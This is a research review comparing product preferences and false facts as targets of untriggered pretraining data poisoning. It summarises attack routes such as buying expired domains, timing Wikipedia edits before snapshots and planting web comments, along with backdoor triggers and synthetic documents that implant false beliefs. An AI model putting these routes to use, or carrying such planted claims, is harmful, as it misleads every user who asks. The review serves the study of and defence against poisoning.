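# Opinions, Rankings and Checkable Facts as Targets of Untriggered Data Poisoning in Language Models

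## Untriggered poisoning and the kinds of question it can target

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers build such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly copied from the web. This is how it acquires its command of language and most of what it can state about the world. In post-training, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant by training it on example answers and rewarding the answers that people, or other models standing in for people, judge to be better. Developers often check the post-training examples closely, but the pretraining text runs to trillions of tokens, which is too much for anyone to read.

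In data poisoning, someone gets text into a model's training data to change what the model later produces. When the poisoning is untriggered, the added text changes the model's answers on some subject for all users, with no special input needed. A printer maker might spread thousands of pages in which its own printers win every comparison, in the hope that a future assistant will recommend them to anyone who asks. A propagandist might do the same with a false date or a view of a war. Few experiments directly compare opinions and checkable facts as targets. The printer maker may have the easier job, because no one can look up the best printer in a reference book.

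### How an outsider's text reaches every user

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to poison training data. The first targets datasets that are only lists of web addresses. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it, and $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image collections. The second is better suited to text and targets Wikipedia snapshots. The snapshot software visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page minutes before the visit, and the edit stays in the snapshot even after a moderator reverts it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, combined the estimate that 6.5% of English Wikipedia is open to such edits with Wikipedia's share of the training data for OLMo,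 an open model. They concluded that an attacker could write up to 0.27% of that data through Wikipedia alone.

Ordinary comment sections give attackers more places to post, but most planted comments never reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed simulated comments through an open data pipeline. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the quality filters then passed 5.5% of the pages that carried them. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13%, or one poisoned page in the training set for roughly every 750 attempts. This probably overstates the attacker's success, since it assumes every comment section is open to posting.

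Deliberately poisoned text is already on the public web. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces the output of tools that opponents of AI built to feed bad text to web crawlers. Common Crawl, the public web archive from which many training sets derive, stored 564 distinct documents from three such sources in the first half of 2026. Most came from mazes of random prose meant to waste a crawler's time, and one maze page from an earlier crawl turned up in FineWeb, a released pretraining corpus. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, a service that generates fluent text and code with planted errors. In tests of three standard filtering pipelines, between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text survived, depending on the pipeline. The filters rejected documents only for their format, not for errors in their content.

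A filter that looks only at form cannot distinguish a false date from a flattering product review. If false facts and preferences differ in how easy they are to plant, the difference must arise after filtering, in what the model learns from the text and in what developers and users do next.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each passage in the data a little more probable. Passages in which HP beats Epson therefore make similar sentences more probable when someone later asks about printers. All users share one set of parameters, so they all get the altered answer.

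In a backdoor attack, by contrast, the attacker plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase. Ordinary tests miss the behaviour because they never include the trigger. Most of the research concerns backdoors. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) treat the trigger as the normal case and classify attacks that leave the user's input unchanged under "identity trigger". Three of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried were backdoors; the fourth, which they call belief manipulation, was untriggered.

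The best-known result in the field also concerns backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training tokens. Graf and colleagues use the same figure of 250 to estimate that an attacker would have to post on 100,000 to a million pages, but nobody has shown that 250 documents can shift an untriggered answer. A claim about printers has to compete with everything else people have written about printers, while a rare trigger phrase has almost no competing text. Zhang and colleagues tested their untriggered attack only at a poison rate (the attacker's share of training tokens) of 0.1%, or a billion tokens in every trillion.

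Untriggered poisoning is also more exposed than a backdoor, because anyone who asks the question sees the planted answer. The attacker has to count on nobody recognising the answer as wrong, and how likely that is depends on the question.

### From facts to judgements

| Kind of question | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | Which is taller, Everest or Mont Blanc? | Any atlas |
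| Obscure fact | In what year did a certain village school open? | A local record, if someone can find it |
| Comparison on one measurable attribute | Which of two printers uses less ink? | A test under stated conditions |
| Overall "best" | Which printer brand is best? | Nothing, until the asker names the criteria |
| Contested judgement | May a government restrict people's movement during civil unrest? | No record or measurement |

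A checkable question is one that an agreed record, a measurement or a proof can settle. The year an obscure school opened is as checkable as the height of Everest, but thousands of pages repeat Everest's height and perhaps only one gives the school's opening year. Researchers call such a shortage of reliable text a data void, and in one, a few sources supply most of what a model can learn. A preference question asks for a choice or a ranking, and its answer depends on criteria or values that the question does not specify. A contested judgement is one on which informed people disagree even when they agree on the facts.

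The questions used in experiments don't fit neatly into these categories. Zhang and colleagues divided their material into product comparisons and factual ones, yet the product questions include which printer is more ink-efficient, which a laboratory could measure, and whether Citroen or Renault has the better roadside assistance, which a reader could largely work out from the two contracts. The set that Graf and colleagues used includes a question about whether the Pfizer or the Moderna vaccine has fewer side effects, which clinical data directly address. Another question is which aircraft pilots prefer to fly, and a survey of pilots would answer it, although the survey would be measuring a preference. Comfort in a car is harder to measure. Some of the planted answers also include a factual claim in the recommendation, for example that most top cargo airlines fly only Boeing aircraft, which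 anyone with the fleet lists could refute.

Even some factual claims are hard to check. One of Zhang and colleagues' false facts is that Yahoo handles more daily searches than Google. This can be checked in principle, but the companies hold most of the data, and the figures change from year to year.

So opinion and fact differ by degree, and a single question can involve both. An experiment that finds questions about products and facts equally easy to poison may have compared two sets of questions that each mix opinion with fact. Its result would be weaker evidence about questions purely of taste.

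### Measuring a leaning

Researchers measure a model's leaning in two main ways. The more direct one uses the probabilities that the model assigns to text. Let x be the question and A and B two possible answers. The leaning towards A is

log p(A|x) − log p(B|x).

Here p(A|x) is the probability that the model produces exactly the words of A after x. It is the product of the probabilities of A's tokens, each given the tokens before it, so its logarithm is a sum. The difference is the log-odds of A against B. Zero means that the two answers are equally probable, and with natural logarithms, 1.1 means that A is about three times as probable as B. A model's prior on the question is the set of probabilities it gives to the competing answers before anyone adds poison.

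Zhang et al. and Graf et al. both compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the order of the names, such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and "Epson makes more ink-efficient printers than HP." They count the attack as a success when the attacker's version is more probable. The method works even on a freshly pretrained model that cannot yet follow instructions, and the log-odds reveal shifts too small to show in conversation.

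One weakness is that language models assign probability to strings of words rather than to meanings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which GPT-3 is asked for the most populous country in North America. The model scores "USA" higher than "Canada", but "Canada" higher than "U.S. of A.", because that abbreviation is rare in any context. The paper corrects for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt. Swapping two names within one sentence removes much of the problem. Comparing a poisoned model with an otherwise identical clean model removes more, because any fixed advantage from wording is present in both and cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's.

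It cancels only if one keeps the numbers, and a count of successes records only whether the poison pushed each number above zero. Suppose poison moves one question from −0.2 to +0.1 and another from −5 to −1. The first counts as a success and the second as a failure, although the second shift is more than ten times as large. This is a serious defect when comparing facts with preferences, because a higher success rate on preferences could mean that the poison moved them further, or only that they started closer to zero.

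The comparison also forces a choice between two sentences that the model might never write. An assistant can name a third brand, or it can hedge by qualifying its answer, listing several options or refusing to choose. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) describes a political proposition that the model Mistral always agreed with in multiple choice and always disagreed with in free text. The gap between forced choices and free text is widest for methods that read only the first token of the reply. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reports, summarising earlier work, that the option with the most probable first token often differs from the answer the model goes on to write, and more so in models that follow instructions poorly. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) used 32 million simulated answers to political surveys to test whether answers stayed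 the same when the options were reworded or reordered. For the larger models, agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. Scoring the complete answer also does better than reading the first token. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) found it the steadiest of three methods overall, though all three shifted with the wording of the prompt.

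The alternative is to let the model answer freely and have a person or another model judge the result. This comes closer to what a user sees and can record hedging, but it can miss small shifts. Shen and colleagues calculate that an answer with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a common setting, so a poisoned leaning can grow considerably before a judge sees any sign of it. The judging also adds noise, especially on contested judgements. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, had GPT-4.1 rate answers on a five-point scale from strong rejection to strong endorsement. When two people rated a hundred of the same answers, they chose the same point only 56% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 95% of the time.

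Answers are easier to judge when a right one exists, but the form of the question still matters. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tests false versions of well-known facts. In one case, a poisoned model answered "ball" where it had earlier answered "puck". It did so for direct and true-or-false questions, but often produced malformed text when the prompt required a bare yes or no.

### The claim to be tested

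The suspicion that preferences are easier targets than facts contains two separate claims. The first is that the model has weaker priors about preferences, with log-odds near zero, so a modest push changes the answer. The second is that facts have defences that preferences lack, because a question such as "which printer is best?" has no correct answer to restore. When a question does have a correct answer, many independent sources repeat it, later training can reward it, and a user or auditor who doubts a reply can look it up.

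Some evidence fits the claim about priors. In the clean models that Graf and colleagues trained, the brand the attacker would later promote won between 51% and 57% of comparisons, which is close to half. But these figures are averages over many questions and three pairs of companies, and strong leanings in opposite directions could produce the same averages. The models were also small, with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

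Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three commercial models chose among ten products that differed only in brand name. One brand was real and nine were invented, and the models recommended the real one in all 670 trials. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, examined 102 models and 42 brand categories and found that the models converge on shared recommendations, often of a specialist brand rather than the market leader. An unknown company that used poisoning to get recommended would face a strong prior. A weak prior is more plausible between established rivals of similar standing, such as HP and Epson.

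Parikh's results also complicate the claim about defences. In three open training pipelines, the part of post-training that teaches a model which of two answers is better shifted brand recommendations by 11 to 24 points, although the training examples contained almost no brands. Post-training can therefore disturb a preference, planted or not, even when no one is trying to correct it.

The two claims lead to different predictions. If only the priors differ, the same quantity of poison should shift the log-odds of facts and preferences by similar amounts but flip more of the preferences. If the defences explain the difference, facts and preferences may look alike straight after poisoning and should diverge later, as post-training and checking reverse the changes to facts but not those to preferences.

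## Why the same amount of text moves some answers more than others

Suppose an attacker publishes as many pages about the best printer as about the height of Everest. Two simple models illustrate why one answer might change while the other doesn't. Their numbers are invented, and each model leaves out most of what happens when a real language model trains.

### A fixed push in log-odds

Treat the poison as a fixed addition to the log-odds. If L is the log-odds of the attacker's answer against its only rival, the probability of the attacker's answer is

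p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

Suppose the poison adds 2 to L, the log-odds of the attacker's answer. This multiplies the odds by about 7.4 wherever L starts. If a preference is evenly split, L starts at 0 and the attacker's answer rises from 50% to 88%. If a false answer starts at L = −6, it rises from 0.25% to 1.8%, so the model still gives the correct answer about 98% of the time. The poison would have to add 6 to L to make the false answer as likely as the correct one.

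Bayes' rule is additive in this way when written in logarithms, where the new log-odds equal the old log-odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies that equation to how a model's behaviour changes with the text in its prompt. Poisoning changes the model's parameters, not its prompt, so the equation is only an analogy here.

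Real shifts can be far larger than 2. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and compared them with models that saw true statements in the same positions. After 500 false statements per country, a model with half a billion parameters still scored the true capital above the false one in 15 of 33 cases. In those cases, the margin of the false capital over the true one, in natural-log units per token, had risen from −18.4 to −0.15. In the cases that flipped, it had risen from −16.4 to +0.30. The answers that did not flip had therefore moved slightly further than those that did, even though they would look resistant if we counted only flips.

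### Counting the texts on each side

A fixed push ignores how much has already been written about the question. The training rule itself suggests how to include it. Each text that gives answer A pushes L up in proportion to 1 − p, because a text the model already expects teaches it little. Each text that gives answer B pushes L down in proportion to p. If A's share of the texts is f, the pushes cancel when

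f(1 − p) = (1 − f)p,

which holds only when p = f. A model that trained long enough on these texts and nothing else would give each answer with the frequency at which the texts give it.

Now let the attacker add 20 texts to three different questions:

| Texts for and against the attacker's answer | Share before | Share after 20 more | Change in log-odds | Texts needed to reach 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
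| 10 and 10 | 50% | 75% | 1.10 | 20 |
| 10 and 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% | 1.10 | 29,990 |
| 100,000 and 100,000 | 50% | 50.005% | 0.0002 | 200,000 |

The poison strongly shifts the answer to the 10–10 question but has almost no visible effect on the other two. Against 10,000 correct texts, the attacker's odds triple, as they do in the 10–10 case, but they start so low that tripling them barely shows. In the question with 200,000 texts, the starting odds are ideal for the attacker, but 20 more texts are too few to change them noticeably. Adding k texts to an answer that already has a texts changes its log-odds by ln(1 + k/a). The number of opposing texts affects only the starting odds, not the size of this change.

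Calling a model's prior on preferences "weak" can mean that opinions are evenly balanced or that little has been written on the subject. Opinions on Coca-Cola and Pepsi may be close to balanced, but people have written about both for generations. Opinions on two small makers of garden hoses may be just as balanced, with only a dozen reviews between them. Enough poison to change the model's answer about the hose makers would have little effect on its answer about the colas. Scarce evidence can also be one-sided. If only one page gives the opening year of a village school, 20 pages with a false year outnumber it, even though the question has a correct answer.

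Log-odds measured at one moment cannot distinguish these cases. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin. An observer who starts with no view of the coin's bias predicts heads with probability 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and also after twenty heads in forty. One more head raises the first prediction to 0.6 but the second only to about 0.51. Similarly, the near-even scores that Graf and colleagues found for brands in their clean models do not show how much text it would take to move them.

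Language models do not weigh evidence strictly by its amount, however. Li and colleagues put coin-toss evidence into the prompts of nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, added new tosses, and worked out how many new tosses the old evidence counted for. For an ideal observer, 64 old tosses count for 64 new ones. Depending on the model, they counted for 20 to 53 when listed one by one and 9 to 151 when summarised as totals. With totals, the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. If models weigh counts this unevenly in a prompt, they may well do so with evidence absorbed in training, though the experiment did not test that.

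### Three vendors almost level

For recommendations, the order of the options matters as well as their probabilities. Suppose an assistant scores three vendors at 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90, and converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing by the total. If poisoning adds 0.2 to the third vendor's score, that vendor's probability rises from about 32% to 36%, and it moves from last place to first.

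| Vendor | Score before | Probability of being named first | Score after | Probability of being named first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 35.0% | 1.00 | 32.7% |
| B | 0.95 | 33.3% | 0.95 | 31.1% |
| C | 0.90 | 31.7% | 1.10 | 36.2% |

If the assistant picks at random according to these probabilities, C gains less than five percentage points, and few users would notice. If it always picks the most probable vendor, C goes from never being first to always being first. The same 0.2 would raise the probability of a false answer that trails by 6 from 0.25% to 0.30%, and an assistant that always picked the most probable answer would still give the correct one every time.

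A small shift can still take a lot of text. In the count model, adding 0.2 to the log-odds takes about 22% more text in C's favour. That is two or three more pages if C already has ten, and about 22,000 more if it has 100,000. Even barely overtaking A takes more than 10% extra. Vendors are also not always this close. The models in *Incumbent Advantage* always chose the real brand over the invented ones, so an unknown company would have no near-tie to exploit.

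### How far training follows the counts

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) comes close to a direct test of the count model. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, depending on model size. This was below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings get more probability. When the errors were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59%.

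So correctness gave an answer little advantage over a falsehood that was equally common and consistent. A propagandist who repeats one false date produces a consistent falsehood, whereas ordinary mistakes vary. One exception was a different false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication in each derivation and left the correct solution with 55.6%. These models were also trained only on these problems. A large model that has learned arithmetic from millions of other pages would start with a strong prior against the false rule.

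Studies of ordinary pretraining also find that frequency matters. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the chance that the open model OLMo recalled a fact correctly rose linearly with the logarithm of how often the fact occurred in its training data, so going from 10 occurrences to 100 helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) predicts a model's choice between two named things from the log of the ratio of their names' frequencies, and its researchers expected this to be the main influence early in training. If brands work the same way, pages that mention a company without praising it could still help it in comparisons.

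Other results fit the models less well. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that when developers fine-tuned a model on updates to some facts, it became more likely to get other facts wrong if they were popular, with links to more of its other knowledge. The model had answered these facts correctly before the updates. A large body of supporting text may therefore protect a fact from direct contradiction but still leave it exposed to changes in related facts.

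*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* challenges the log-odds picture more directly. The study trained Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on false claims, then used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to estimate on a scale from 0 to 1 how far the models treated related statements as true. For the claim that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet, one related statement was that schools had updated their science curricula. Statements that started near 0 or 1 moved more than those near 0.5, which is the opposite of what a fixed push in log-odds predicts. Part of the pattern is probably arithmetic, since a statement that starts at 0.95 has little room to rise. The statements were also all related to the trained claims, not the claims themselves. Still, I would not assume that a confident answer can't be moved. A fixed push also doesn't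 predict the abrupt flips that *Layer of Truth* recorded during training.

### False facts from plausible to absurd

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how a claim's initial plausibility affects whether training can make a model believe it. They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. They were interested in safety research, where giving a model a false belief would help in testing it, but the method closely resembles untriggered poisoning.

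For each false claim, the researchers described the background and consequences of a world in which it was true, then had a language model write news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents from that world. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant that had already been through post-training, on each claim, using 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Half of the training documents were therefore poisoned, a far higher share than an outsider could arrange in pretraining, so the study shows which false claims are harder to implant but provides little evidence about the poison rate an attacker would need.

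The 24 claims fell into four groups:

| Group | Example of a false claim | What the model already had against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No contradicting text |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
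| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

To see how much text each claim needed, the researchers also trained models on 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Belief in the falsehood, as judged from the models' answers, typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. With 10,000, the models gave the false answer to most direct questions about the subtle claims and the events before the cutoff. Belief in the egregious claims kept rising with more documents, and these claims also needed more varied ones. When the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, belief in the plausible claims fell little, while belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%.

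The model's prior, measured as the probability it gave to a false answer before training, predicted much of the difference between claims. The researchers measured this with multiple-choice questions that had one option fitting the truth and one fitting the falsehood. On most of their tests, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in later success among the 24 claims (r² near 0.6). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

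This supports the idea that the starting point matters, but it doesn't show whether volume of text is the reason. The researchers did not count the documents that contradicted each claim, and their groups don't separate volume from how badly a claim fits the other facts the model has learned. An inverse cube law, for example, contradicts both many statements about gravity and the orbits of the planets.

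The apparent credibility of the source made little difference. The models believed the claims about equally whether the documents were rewritten to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, though the rewriting also made the documents more generic. Belief depended more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. The count model treats every text as equal, and these results suggest that this is a reasonable approximation. But each model was trained on only one version of the documents, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a reputable source and a doubtful one disagree.

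### Beliefs under pressure

A planted claim is more useful to an attacker if the model uses it in other work and defends it when a user objects. Slocum and colleagues tested both. A model trained to treat 450°F as the correct temperature for baking cakes, instead of the usual 350°F, used the false figure in related tasks, such as estimating a bakery's spending on oven maintenance. Variety in the documents also greatly improved the model's use of the false claim in tasks several steps removed, though it made little difference to answers to direct questions.

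The researchers then tested whether the models would abandon the planted beliefs. They told the models that their training had just included something false and that they should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false claim, and had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim over four turns. Most of the planted beliefs survived, and some models tried to persuade Claude with details from their training documents. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length before it answers, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning barely changed the rate of false answers.

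Whether a model treated an egregious claim as true depended more on how the question came up. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet called it false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that contained it. The more plausible claims produced fewer such inconsistencies. The researchers also trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter model to separate planted falsehoods from truths. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed every one about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

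In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used the same four groups with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They trained 25 copies on one false fact each, using 10,000 documents per copy, and compared them with a single model trained to accept any fact that appeared in a marked part of its prompt. When a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, the separately trained copies kept asserting their false facts more often. However, those copies also lost much of their ability to tell real people and places from invented ones. Poisoning at that intensity would risk making a model visibly worse at other things.

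None of the 24 claims was a preference, and Slocum and colleagues list non-factual, normative beliefs among the things they did not test, so applying their results to product rankings is inference. The inference is reasonable for the effect of the prior, because if a near-even prior makes a false event easy to install, it should do the same for a preference between two similar printers. The robustness results are harder to apply to preferences. A model examining a claim about gravity can find many conflicts with physics, but it would find very few problems with the claim that HP makes the nicer printer, so a preference might survive criticism better than an egregious falsehood does. Or it might affect the model's behaviour less, because fewer conclusions follow from it.

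There is some evidence that planted opinions spread less than planted facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents shifted the models' sentiment on direct questions about those subjects, but not their behaviour on practical tasks or on loosely related questions. The false baking temperature affected both. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

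### Why 250 documents is the wrong yardstick

Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, while Slocum and colleagues needed 2,000 to 10,000. The gap in tokens is smaller, about 420,000 against one to five million, because Souly's documents were longer. The studies differed more in what the poison had to compete with.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The success of a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, also depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

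This is unsurprising under the count model. Before the attack, the training data contains almost no examples of what should follow the trigger. Afterwards, it contains 250 documents in which gibberish follows the trigger and almost none in which anything else does. Training on twenty times as much clean text doesn't change these counts, because the clean text doesn't contain the trigger.

For a question about printers, by contrast, ordinary texts dilute the poisoned ones. Suppose 10 ordinary texts favour each of two brands, and 20 poisoned texts raise the attacker's brand to 75% of the total. If the training data grows twentyfold, and writing about printers grows in proportion, 200 ordinary texts favour each brand. The same 20 poisoned texts then raise the attacker's share to only 52%, and reaching 75% takes 400.

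Clean text can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for users with other names or no name, the second model answered in German on 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. They explain that lists without Michael were paired with normal behaviour, and this contrast led training to attach the German to his name. The effect disappeared when they removed the names from the data.

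In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, training a model on risky financial advice alone made it give harmful answers to every kind of prompt. When they added a trigger to the bad advice and mixed in general instruction data, the harmful answers appeared only on prompts with the trigger. The combination removed them from the ordinary prompts that an attacker without a trigger needs to affect. These experiments fine-tuned small models, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how strong it would be in pretraining.

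When Souly and colleagues continued training the language-switching models on clean data, even the backdoor slowly weakened. They leave open whether other behaviours would need more poison. In untriggered poisoning, a rarely discussed subject may be the closest equivalent to a rare trigger. If almost nobody writes about a product or a village school, a larger training set adds little that competes with the attacker's pages, so the same number of poisoned pages might still be enough to change the model's answers.

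## Product preferences and false facts in controlled pretraining experiments

Two studies, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Graf and colleagues, come closer to what an outside attacker would do than those of Souly, Slocum and their colleagues. Both teams trained models from scratch on web text containing a small share of untriggered poison, then turned the models into assistants. Zhang and colleagues planted product preferences and false facts, while Graf and colleagues planted only preferences but at three doses.

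### One hundred pairs in the same training data

In a 2025 paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo's code to train models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the text collection OLMo's developers used, and one token in every thousand was poison.

The poison covered 50 pairs of competing products, such as Fitbit and Garmin, and 50 pairs for factual comparison, such as whether the hippopotamus or the elephant is heavier. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with one answer that favoured the attacker's choice and one that favoured the alternative. The researchers put 40 of the questions into the training data with the attacker's answers and kept the other 10 for testing, so the models were tested on new questions about pairs that were already in their training data.

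The poisoned texts were short chats between a user and an assistant, written in the chat formats of five existing models. The researchers left out the format they later used in post-training, because a real attacker would not know it.

The pairs apparently shared the 0.1% poison rate. The researchers planned to release 105 saved models, covering seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. Six of the seven settings were backdoors, which leaves one for all the planted beliefs. If so, 100 million tokens of poison covered 100 pairs, or about a million tokens (0.001% of the training data) per pair. The chats are only a few dozen tokens long, so each of the 4,000 must have appeared hundreds of times.

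In post-training, the researchers first used supervised fine-tuning on general conversations and safe replies to harmful requests, then direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. They used the same two collections of general conversations for both steps, and did not design either step to correct the planted claims.

Both kinds of belief shifted towards the attacker's choice, and the shifts were still measurable after the two steps. Zhang and colleagues give the results for each model size only as bar charts, without exact values. The charts show how many more comparisons the attacker's choice won in poisoned models than in clean ones, on scales marked up to 25 percentage points for both products and facts. Other charts show the total share of comparisons it won, on a scale marked up to 80%. The attack therefore changed a substantial minority of answers.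 The researchers saw no clear relation between model size and the strength of the effect.

The paper also prints a few of the models' answers. After both post-training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model denied that Texas is larger than California and gave Texas's area as 121,500 square miles and California's as 126,500. Any atlas would show that both figures are wrong. Before post-training, the same model recommended HP over Epson for high-volume printing because of HP's wider range of printers and its paper handling, which most users would take for ordinary advice.

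### Different starting points

Zhang and colleagues chose their targets differently for the two kinds of question. They picked the brand to promote at random in each product pair, but promoted the wrong answer in every factual pair. The results therefore may not show that facts are as easy to plant as preferences.

When the attacker's brand is chosen at random, a clean model should favour it about half the time, however strong the model's preferences are, because the random choice is equally likely to pick the brand the model already ranks higher. Poisoning can then raise the score only on the other half of the comparisons. When the target is a false fact, a clean model favours the attacker's answer only as often as it gets the fact wrong.

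Suppose a clean model gives the attacker's preferred answer in 50% of the product comparisons and 20% of the factual ones, and the poison adds 20 percentage points to both. In every 100 product comparisons, the attacker gains 20 of the 50 they were losing, or 40%. In every 100 factual comparisons, they gain 20 of the 80 they were losing, or only 25%. The same increase in points therefore represents a larger share of the available preferences than of the available facts. Percentages also don't show how far each answer had to move in log-odds.

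A second difference may have had the opposite effect, making the facts look easier to plant. Each factual pair came with a single attribute, such as height or date of birth, so its 50 questions were presumably rewordings of one another. The product pairs had no fixed attribute, and the published examples for printers cover reliability, ink efficiency and suitability for high-volume printing. A model trained to call HP more reliable has to generalise to prefer HP on ink use, which is a bigger step than repeating that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest when the question is reworded.

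A fairer comparison of facts and products would always promote the answer that the clean model ranked lower. It would also match the two sets on their starting log-odds and on how much the test questions differed from the training questions, then report the change in log-odds as well as how often the promoted answer won. Researchers could do part of this with the answer probabilities that Zhang and colleagues already computed.

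### How much the models knew

The models had also seen only about 5% of the text in a full OLMo training run. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo of the same size. On one test of yes-or-no questions, it scored 53% and the full model scored 73%. Across the five sizes, the average rose only from 47% for the smallest model to 51% for the largest. This narrow range of ability may be why no pattern by size appeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest incomplete training as a possible reason.

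Poisoning should change a fact more easily in a model that knows it weakly, but models learn famous facts early. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested 40 snapshots of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model taken during training. The model first reached 80% correct after roughly 105 billion tokens on questions such as a country's capital or the city where a company is based. It needed nearly 300 billion for questions whose answer was a person's name, such as the director of a film. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* also reports that OLMo could recall many frequently mentioned facts at early checkpoints. The largest of the poisoned models had probably learned a good deal about Everest by the end of its 100 billion tokens, though the smaller ones may have learned less.

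In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked how models learn to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At first, the models tended to choose the name that had occurred more often in their training data. Later they favoured either the first or the last name in the question, and only then chose by actual size. The phases came in the same order in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, although a phase was missing for some tasks and model sizes. In the small models that the researchers trained themselves, accuracy stayed higher through the end of training when the correct answer was also the more common name.

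This makes it hard to guess how strongly a model favoured a false fact before poisoning. One of the planted claims was that Europe is larger than Africa. If web text mentions Europe more often, a model that still relies on frequency would lean towards the false answer from the start. The same reliance would make it lean away from the planted claim that Yahoo handles more searches than Google. Before poisoning, the model may therefore have rated some of the 50 false facts about as likely as the true answers, or more likely.

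A full training run would not necessarily have protected the facts. At a constant poison rate, twenty times as much text also contains twenty times as much poison. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the damage from poison changed over the course of training and with model size, but it measured only how well models predicted clean text, not how they answered questions. The pretraining experiment shows that models can learn false facts during pretraining and retain them after general post-training. It doesn't show how easily poison would change a fully trained model's answers about Everest compared with its answers about Epson.

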